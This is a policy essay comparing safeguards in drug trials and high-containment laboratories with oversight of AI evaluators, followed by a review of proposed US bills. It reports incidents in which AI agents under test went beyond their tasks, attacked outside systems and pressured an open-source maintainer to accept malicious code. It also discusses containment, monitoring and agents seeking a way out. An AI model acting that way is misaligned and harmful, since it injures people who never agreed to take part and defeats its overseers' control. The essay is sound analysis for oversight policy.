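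Companies do report, but many of their reports are not useful. When FDA staff examined a random sample of 160 urgent reports on cancer drugs, they judged only 22 informative. Many described events that the patient's illness could easily explain. Companies have a reason to over-report, because they risk a penalty for omitting an event but not for sending an uninformative report. A report can also come too late to protect other participants. At Rennes, the company told the regulator four days after the volunteer went into hospital. That would have met the American seven-day limit, but the other men had received their next dose the morning after he was admitted.

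#### Inspection

Inspectors can visit a trial site, compare the company's data with patients' records and check that staff followed the plan. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over the previous several years. Inspectors usually arrive after the trial has finished, so they can still check whether the results are reliable, but it is too late to protect the people who took part.

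#### Disclosure of financial interests

A company that asks the FDA to approve a drug must disclose what the researchers who tested it stood to gain. The eCFR's *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998) lists four kinds of interest:

- pay that depends on the result of the trial
- a patent or other property interest in the product
- more than $50,000 of shares in the company, or a stake of any size if its shares are not publicly traded
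- more than $25,000 in other payments, such as consulting fees or research grants, not counting the cost of running trials.

Interests held by a researcher's spouse and dependent children count too, and the limits on shares and payments apply until a year after the trial. The FDA does not ban these interests. If one raises a serious question about the data, the agency can audit the researcher's results, ask for another study or disregard the trial.

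The rule addresses whether a drug works more than whether a trial is safe. It generally excludes the earliest safety trials, so it would not normally cover one like TGN1412. Compliance has also been poor. In 2009 the health department's inspector general found that 42% of the approved applications it reviewed lacked some required financial information, and that only 1% of researchers had disclosed an interest. The FDA had no complete list of researchers, so it could not tell how many researchers' information was missing.

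Under these thresholds, AI evaluators would have to disclose some interests that they now disclose only by choice, including any stake a tester holds in a privately held developer. METR's free model usage is harder to classify. The $400,000 worth that its investigators used at OpenAI might be exempt as a cost of the study, while general usage for METR's other research would look more like a grant.

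### Pirbright: when the regulator is also the customer

Laboratories that work with dangerous germs are a closer parallel to AI testing than drug trials are, because they can harm people nearby, while drug trials mostly endanger people who have agreed to take part.

In August 2007, cattle on a farm in Surrey caught foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of livestock. Laboratories used the strain, but it no longer circulated among animals. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and Merial, a private vaccine maker, both worked with it at a shared site a few miles away in Pirbright. The disease reached eight farms. Farmers across the country could not move or export animals, and the outbreak cost the government tens of millions of pounds.

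The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, led the investigation and concluded that live virus had probably leaked from damaged drains on the site, and that vehicles from building work had carried contaminated soil onto nearby roads. The drains ran from the laboratories to a final treatment plant, so they were part of the containment system. The institute owned them and Merial used them. People on the site had known for several years that the drains needed work, but nobody had replaced them.

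The environment ministry, Defra, was responsible for licensing and inspecting both laboratories. It also paid the institute for research and disease testing, and bought vaccine from Merial. Defra could have demanded new drains, but it might then have had to help pay for them or do without services it needed in an outbreak. Nobody proved that this conflict of interest caused the leak, but it gave Defra a reason not to inspect the laboratories too closely.

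The government commissioned several reviews. One, by Bill Callaghan, a former chair of the body that oversaw HSE, recommended moving inspections from Defra to a single regulator for human and animal germs. HSE took over the inspections in 2008, and the government later paid for a new high-security laboratory at Pirbright.

Merial restarted work before the Callaghan review was finished. In November 2007 a faulty valve let live virus into the drains again, but this time it stayed within the site's containment system. The repeat incident is a warning about resuming dangerous work before an outside review is complete, as both AISI and Anthropic did in 2026.

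The neighbours got little redress. In 2009 the High Court rejected claims by farmers whose animals had not caught the disease but who had lost money because of the restrictions. HSE also has limited power over the state's own laboratories, because it can inspect and formally censure a government department but cannot prosecute it.

### Who inspects the CDC's laboratories?

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, has a similar conflict because it regulates the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and also runs some of them.

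In June 2014, scientists at a high-security CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals to kill them, then sent the material to colleagues in less secure laboratories. Their method did not reliably kill anthrax, and they had checked for growth for only 24 hours. About a week later, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate that staff had left in an incubator. The CDC thought that about 75 employees might have been exposed to live anthrax, but none fell ill.

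The CDC's own report put most weight on the lack of a written plan that senior staff had reviewed and approved. A reviewer might have asked why the scientists were using a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked. The colleagues who received the samples took few precautions because they wrongly believed the bacteria were dead. Claude's prompts in Irregular's environment contained a similar false assurance.

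While investigating, the CDC's leaders learned of another accident. One of the agency's flu laboratories had sent a sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu virus to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. That laboratory had told CDC scientists about the contamination in May, but the agency's leaders did not find out until about six weeks later.

Under a 2012 agreement, the Department of Agriculture leads inspections of the CDC's laboratories, and the CDC leads inspections of the department's. The agreement did not prevent the anthrax incident, but it meant that outsiders with legal powers and relevant expertise could inspect the laboratories straight afterwards. They found further problems, including poorly secured anthrax.

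Because each agency inspects the other, each has a reason to be lenient, as the American accounting firms had when they reviewed one another. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2017 that the programme was not fully independent for this reason, and cited Britain's HSE as a regulator that was separate from the laboratories. Swapping inspectors is still much better than self-inspection, and a government can arrange it without creating a new agency.

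### Would these safeguards work for AI tests?

| Safeguard | Drug trials and laboratories | AISI's test | Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a risky design | Regulator and ethics committee approve a trial | AISI accepted the risk itself | No outside approval reported |
| Power to stop | Fixed stopping rules, sometimes an outside board | AISI's staff, after an alert | No clear owner |
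| Deadline for reporting serious harm | 24 hours to the company, then 7 or 15 days to the US regulator | None | None for the evaluator |
| Warning to others at risk | Company must warn other researchers using the drug | None required | None required; Irregular told OpenAI after two days |
| Separate inspector | MHRA or FDA for trials; HSE or another department for laboratories | None | None |

#### Prior approval

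Requiring full approval for every AI test would be too slow, because evaluators often have only days to test a model and a 120-day review would finish long after its release. The British system for drug trials is a better example to follow, since it sends only designs with particular warning signs to specialists. In an AI test, an obvious warning sign would be switching off the cyber classifier while leaving internet access on. Reviewers could also approve a test environment once and let evaluators reuse it.

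They would also need to say when an approval runs out. Researchers who want to exceed the doses in an approved trial plan must apply for approval again. AISI did the equivalent of raising the dose when it put much more capable models into a set-up it had judged safe for weaker ones. A rule that a stronger model needs a new approval would have forced somebody to reconsider internet access before July. Reviewers might still have allowed it, especially if they allowed open access in their own tests.

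#### Stopping a test

Starting with a single trial works less well in AI testing than in drug trials. TGN1412 injured everyone who received it, so treating one volunteer first would have revealed the danger. Mythos 5 went outside its task in 9 of 43 runs at AISI, so a single trial run would have had about a four in five chance of missing the problem. At that rate, AISI would have needed ten runs for a 90% chance of seeing it, assuming the runs were independent. At Irregular's rate of less than one incident in 10,000 simulations, a few trial runs would almost certainly have shown nothing.

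Fixed stopping rules transfer much better. An evaluator could decide in advance that any contact with an address outside the test halts every run until someone has explained the contact. Under a rule like the European one for volunteers, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had to stop their hacking evaluation when they learned of the scanning on 27 June, and discuss it afterwards. Someone outside the team should also decide whether to restart, since the team wants its results.

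A stopping rule only works if the test is monitored. Doctors in a clinical trial can see a volunteer shivering, but nobody was watching AISI's agents, and an outside board that met weekly would have been too slow to stop them. For tests like AISI's, software would have to enforce the rule, with a person on call who can't override it alone.

#### Reporting times

A seven-day limit would have changed little for AISI or Anthropic, which both published within a week of discovering their incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to warn the affected agency at least three weeks earlier.

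The duty to warn other researchers may be the most useful part of the drug rules, because Irregular supplied the same environment to several developers, much as a drug company supplies one drug to several hospitals. The large number of uninformative drug reports is a reason to keep the trigger for a warning simple, such as any unauthorised access to an outsider's system.

#### A separate regulator

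AISI resembles a laboratory that does not yet have a regulator, since no outside inspector is responsible for checking its tests. The Pirbright case suggests that inspection by the ministry in charge, which also relies on AISI's advice, would not be enough. The CDC arrangement would be easier to copy, but the inspector would need to be able to assess a network and should not have helped build it. The second requirement counts against the National Cyber Security Centre.

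### People who never agreed to take part

The comparison with drug trials fails because trial participants consent. The men in the TGN1412 trial had volunteered, and staff had checked their health beforehand. They knew that they were in an experiment and whom to contact if they felt ill. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code did not know that he was in an experiment or whom to contact about it. He had no chance to refuse to take part, and at first he had no way to learn that the people writing to him were not real.

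Evaluators could not fix this by asking permission, because they don't know in advance whom an agent might target, and nobody could meaningfully consent to an attack by an agent that is supposed to stay inside a simulation. They could recruit volunteers, such as companies willing to let agents attack their systems, but that would protect outsiders only if the agents attacked no one else.

Medicine does allow some research without consent, for instance on new treatments for people who arrive at hospital unconscious. American rules then require additional safeguards. Researchers must consult the local community, announce the trial publicly and set up an independent monitoring board, which the FDA otherwise leaves mostly to the company's judgement. The patient must also have some prospect of benefiting. A bystander in an AI test gets no benefit beyond what everyone gains from safer models, so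 by medical standards the case for exposing him to any foreseeable risk is weak.

High-security laboratories do not ask their neighbours for consent either. Regulators judge them on whether their drains, filters and procedures keep germs inside. Containment is a better standard for a hacking test than informed consent, but AI is harder to contain. The virus at Pirbright escaped because a pipe leaked, whereas an AI agent that is stuck on its task may search for a way out.

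## Which reforms are proposed, and what would they have changed in 2026?

Reformers have proposed a public body to investigate AI incidents, licences for auditors, government testers inside AI companies, and private standards for audits. All are aimed mainly at developers, and most would affect an evaluator only indirectly. None would clearly have prevented AISI's incident in July 2026. An investigating body would have made the most difference afterwards, because someone other than the testers could have demanded the evidence.

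All the bills are American, and none was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out the first three in the table as serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models.

| Proposal | Main idea | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Introduced in July with sponsors from both parties; since revised by Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
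| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release, with private auditors | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | Proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal; not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits against developers | Announced by Trahan in October |
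| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | Shown privately to lawmakers |

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The question in 2022

Algorithm auditors were worrying about their own accountability well before AI agents could carry out attacks. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithm audits or was directly relevant to them. They received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leaders in the field.

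They found no agreed definition of an audit, so a company could announce that its system had passed one without telling the public much. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings so that others could review them, and a standard way to report harm. They also recommended formally evaluating auditors and "potentially" accrediting them.

The survey distinguished second-party auditors, who are contractors to the company they examine, from third-party auditors, who have no contract with it. Irregular would have been a second-party auditor. But the survey was about the quality of audits, mostly of systems that might discriminate against people, and did not cover the possibility that an audit itself might injure a bystander.

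### A public investigating body

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want Congress to create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, the only outsiders who had examined those facts did so with OpenAI's consent.

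Arnold and Llerena model their proposal on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. It can subpoena documents, and aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records. An AI equivalent could compel testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. Arnold and Llerena would let the agency open an investigation only after a clear trigger and would limit the investigation to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that a company did not face several inquiries at once.

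Others have asked for something similar without a new agency. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition's letter asking the administration to open its own inquiry with help from independent auditors. The Office of Rep. Casar told OpenAI that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the records to the public. That criticism is a little harsh on the investigators, but a body with subpoena power could have asked why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, which METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

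The aviation model also suits government testers. The NTSB investigates crashes of most government aircraft, apart from those of the armed forces and intelligence agencies, so Congress has a precedent for letting an AI investigation body cover CAISI. The NTSB lets airlines and manufacturers contribute experts to an investigation but writes the conclusions itself. An AI investigation body would need the same help from developers, at least at first, because few other people can interpret an agent's records.

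The United States has tried a weaker version for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 under an executive order, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a serious intrusion into government email. But the board had no subpoena power, and no law guaranteed its existence. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies. An AI board that depended on an executive order could end the same way, perhaps after publishing a report that embarrassed a government institute.

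### Licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act would create a market in auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. The Commerce Department would license them and set rules on their funding and conflicts of interest. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described a House bill under which the department would accredit auditors. This appears to be the same bill, since the date and number of sponsors match. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the July version went to the House energy and commerce committee and the House science committee.

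Supporters think private specialists would do the work better than a government department. Policy Gradients, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points to their expertise, greater capacity and competitive incentives. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes that the bill does not write a single testing method into law. Auditors would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke an auditor's licence if its work failed in practice.

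The details below come from the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Trahan's revision may have changed some of them. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly outside audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to keep a licensed auditor, which would report at least every six months. The licensed auditor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. METR has not had that protection in its work with developers.

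An auditor could lose its licence if it misled the government about its methods, lost its independence or approved a developer whose models then proved too dangerous. In the last case, it could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. These rules are sensible for judging an auditor's opinion, but none of the listed grounds covers harm to outsiders from the auditor's own tests.

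The bill also would not have required Irregular to have a licence for its 2026 work. Licences are for auditors who assess whether a developer manages catastrophic risks properly, and Irregular supplied test environments. Irregular would have had to follow the rules only if it had become an auditor or done part of an assessment as an auditor's subcontractor. AISI would not have needed a licence either.

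The July bill's reporting rule might have been more useful. Unlike California's law, it counts any "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The bill does not define "loss of control", but if the term covers an agent that attacks strangers during a test, Anthropic would have had to report both the Irregular incidents and AISI's, even though it did not run AISI's test. The bill still would not have required the evaluators to report anything.

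The plan's main weakness may be the office in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the Act does little to establish this office. It also points out that the official in charge could raise the computing threshold for a regulated model but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models could fall below the threshold, and the official could not respond.

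Two advocacy campaigns wanted more from Congress. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the July bill overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that audits had to be compulsory and independent, and that the government, not companies, had to set safety standards.

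Anthropic's draft is closer to the existing system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says, citing Politico, that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it. Few other proposals give evaluators their own reporting duty, but this one concerns dangers they find in a model. An evaluator whose test had broken into a small company's database would probably not have to report the break-in.

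Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. By that date, Congress will not have decided who qualifies as an auditor, and there will be no federal licensing scheme.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" and complained that companies write their own rules while their models escape test environments and hack other companies. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, emphasised clear rules and an outside check on developers' work.

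*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy plan, also argues for permanent examiners. It notes that the Pentagon stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built, while outside AI researchers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong. Before an outside test causes an incident, an examiner already on site could ask how the developer supervises such tests.

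Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three main bills. Under it, the government could block a model that failed its safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. That liability rule could have helped the companies hacked from Irregular's environment, because they might not have had to prove anyone's intent. It would also have given Anthropic a financial reason to check the network before handing over a model. The bill's wording would determine whether Anthropic also had to pay for harm in a test that AISI had designed.

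The bill's main problem is that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the power to halt a dangerous model would start almost at once. If Congress had passed the bill on 1 January 2026, the delayed measures would have started in July 2027.

Government evaluators can also cause incidents, as AISI did. In their announcement, the sponsors promise strong government oversight of developers but do not mention oversight of the government's own testers. CAISI would take on far more dangerous work, and its current budget is small. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill raises the same concern. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan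 moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September.

Trahan's other proposal, the CLAIM Act, deals only with lawsuits. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A company harmed by an outside test might therefore find it easier to sue the developer than the evaluator.

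### Private standards and assurance levels

AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, wants to make the depth of an audit easier to judge. Its *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. A first-level audit is limited in time and access. At the fourth level, auditors would check a developer continuously and could detect an attempt to deceive them. A customer or government could then see how much confidence an audit deserved, not just that it had taken place.

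AVERI argues that public transparency is not enough, because some safety information is legitimately secret and most readers could not interpret it anyway. An auditor with deep access can examine it and publish a judgement. Private standards can also change faster than laws. Insurers, investors or large customers could insist on a certain level without waiting for Congress.

The levels would measure how thoroughly an auditor had examined a developer, not whether an evaluator ran its own tests safely. AEF-1, the evaluators' existing standard, doesn't measure that either. A high-level audit of Anthropic could have covered its arrangements with Irregular. An auditor who compared the prompt's statement about internet access with the actual network would have found the fault in minutes. But a developer in a hurry could choose a lower-level audit or none.

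### Applying the proposals to AISI and Irregular

The table assumes that each scheme was fully working before the tests began. For AISI, the rows on an investigating body and government evaluators assume that Britain had copied the American proposal. An asterisk marks an inference; the other answers follow directly from the July bill.

| Proposal | Test | Would it cover the evaluator? | Prevent the incident? | Shorten the delay? | Produce an outside account? |
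|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating body | AISI | Yes, if it had power over government departments* | No* | Hardly* | Yes* |
| Investigating body | Irregular | Yes, if outside tests could trigger an inquiry* | No* | Not before discovery* | Yes* |
| Licensed auditors | AISI | No | No* | Slightly, but only for the US government* | No* |
| Licensed auditors | Irregular | No | Possibly, if the auditor examined Anthropic's outside tests* | Possibly, for the same reason* | Partly* |
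| Government evaluators in companies | AISI | It would be the evaluator* | No* | No* | No* |
| Government evaluators in companies | Irregular | Only through the developer* | Possibly* | Possibly* | Possibly, from government staff* |
| Assurance levels | AISI | No* | No* | No* | No* |
| Assurance levels | Irregular | Only through the developer* | Possibly, at a high level* | Possibly* | Only if the findings were published* |

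The proposals would have helped more with Irregular's tests than with AISI's, which had no regulated company in charge. A developer was responsible for Irregular's tests, so an auditor or examiner at Anthropic could have asked for proof that the network was closed, or asked why nobody had read the transcripts from April.

Reporting deadlines would have made little difference to either case. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on 27 July, the day Anthropic tried to contact the victims and three days before it told the public. For AISI's incident, the 72 hours would have started only when Anthropic had enough information to believe it had lost control of its model. Even if AISI had told Anthropic immediately, the deadline would have been 31 July, four days before AISI published. The report would have gone confidentially to the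 US government, and the maintainer might never have seen it.

An investigating body would have helped most with the remaining uncertainty. METR's review of AISI's incident was apparently still unpublished in December. The NTSB typically issues a preliminary report within about a month of a crash, though a full investigation often takes a year or two. An investigating body on that schedule would have given the public a basic independent account of AISI's test in early September, before AISI resumed most of its work.

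Congress could make the bills much more relevant to evaluators with a small change. Anyone who tests an advanced model with reduced safeguards could be covered by the duties to keep records, check containment and report incidents. Currently, under the July text, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. That exemption is reasonable for rules about product releases, but a model on an evaluator's computer can still attack people.

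### Would penalties discourage honesty and realistic tests?

An evaluator that expects a fine or a lawsuit has a reason to write less down, search its old transcripts less carefully and describe an attack as a minor fault. Companies may already have learned this from California's case against OpenAI. The complaint relies partly on incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators, so a company that had counted fewer incidents would have given the state less evidence.

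Aviation rules treat safety reports differently from the conduct they describe. American law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can use the underlying facts. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. An AI scheme could similarly waive fines for an evaluator that promptly reported an open connection before anyone was hurt, while leaving any victims free to claim compensation.

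The largest penalties should fall on those who hide incidents or destroy records. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, with a penalty that the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) summarises as up to $1 million per violation per day. This makes it expensive for a developer to stay silent about an incident it knows of, but does nothing about a developer that avoids finding out. A duty to search the logs after every dangerous test would address this better than a higher fine.

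If evaluators were liable for everything an agent did, they might make their tests less realistic by cutting internet access and switching filters back on, and so miss abilities that criminals would later exploit. Small non-profits might also be unable to buy insurance. But AISI said it could resume most of its evaluations within about two months, with tight network controls and live monitoring, so safer tests appear practical. Some tests will still need an open internet connection. Because the public benefits from the results, the law could allow these tests with prior approval and a plan for compensating outsiders, who should not have to bear the losses.

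The objection is therefore a good argument against punishing every disclosed mistake, and a poor one against compulsory reporting.

### How much do secrecy and national security limit outside access?

Outside reviewers may need access to unreleased models, working attack methods and, at a government institute, classified information. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Developers might also stop trusting an evaluator that had to give their secrets to a public investigator.

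The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives deals with developers' secrets by controlling how auditors handle them. A developer could require annual auditors to work on its premises and forbid them from copying documents or taking notes. Licensed auditors would have to describe any important limit on their access. Developers could redact what they published, but they would have to explain the redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the government a complete copy. The government could then check whether a developer had redacted text to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment, whereas METR's readers have had to take the reason for redactions on trust.

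Giving the government a complete copy is less reassuring when the government ran the test. Anyone investigating AISI would need security clearance and independence from the department responsible for AISI. Britain's Defence Safety Authority is a partial precedent. It investigates serious military accidents separately from the units involved, and the Ministry of Defence publishes redacted reports. The authority is still part of the ministry, so an AI version would be more convincing if it reported to Parliament.

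AISI's August report showed how much a tester can safely publish. National security may justify withholding an exploit or a classified test question, but it rarely justifies withholding who approved internet access or how long the test went unmonitored.

### Does every auditor need another auditor?

If AISI needs an inspector because it might make mistakes or protect itself, the inspector might do the same. Any more senior body placed above the inspector would need checking for the same reason. The FRONTIER Act's licensing office, for example, could be as weak or biased as the auditors it supervises. The July bill would add another layer of oversight by having the Government Accountability Office report annually on whether auditors were still independent.

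Taken literally, the objection would rule out every kind of oversight, including courts and elections. A system of checks can work without a perfect body at the top, as long as it is likely to expose careless or dishonest work and doesn't take more money or effort than people will accept.

#### Random checks

Each layer of checking can be much smaller than the one below. Suppose inspectors repeat a random fifth of 100 tests, as engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat, and other inspectors repeat a fifth of those checks. The first layer has 20 checks, the second four, and the third, on average, fewer than one. Even if the layers continued forever, they would add only 25 checks to the original 100 tests.

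Even a small chance of being caught can deter evaluators from skipping safety checks. If an evaluator saves $20,000 by skipping a check, and an inspector has a one in five chance of catching it, the expected penalty exceeds the saving when the penalty is more than $100,000. Losing a contract or licence could easily cost more than that.

Evaluators could inspect one another, with a public lottery deciding who inspects whom, so there would be no need for an overseer with better judgment than theirs. A lenient evaluator could not count on the organisation it inspected to return the favour, as reviewers could when the big accounting firms reviewed one another. With only a few qualified evaluators, the same pairs would come up often, so the draw should include ordinary security firms for checks on networks and records.

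Random checks still fail when all the inspectors share a mistaken belief, as many evaluators did about open internet access before July.

#### Publication

Publishing the methods, approvals and results lets outsiders check them without being appointed. Outsiders were surprisingly effective in 2026, finding the malicious package from Anthropic's test, the agents' messages on the German wiki and the flaw in METR's website. None of them needed a licence, and an evaluator could not have tried to please them because it could not have known in advance who they would be.

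Volunteers tend to check work that is interesting and public, so they may ignore a dull safety report or have no access to a private test. Random checks are better for work that nobody would otherwise read. Publishing the inspectors' reports lets outsiders compare them and notice an inspector who never finds anything wrong.

#### Liability

Victims can notice harm such as a deleted database without an auditor's help. The right to sue gives them a reason to investigate even when every official check has failed, and a court can order the evaluator to hand over its records. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect an evaluator before covering it, because they would pay for its mistakes.

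Courts make errors too, but appeals eventually end and somebody has to pay, without anyone having to assume that the last judge was right.

Liability works only if victims discover the intrusion and can prove a loss worth suing over. A duty to warn victims would help them discover intrusions. A fixed payment to people targeted by an agent could help those with small losses. The maintainer in AISI's test, for example, would not have to prove that his lost time had a market price.
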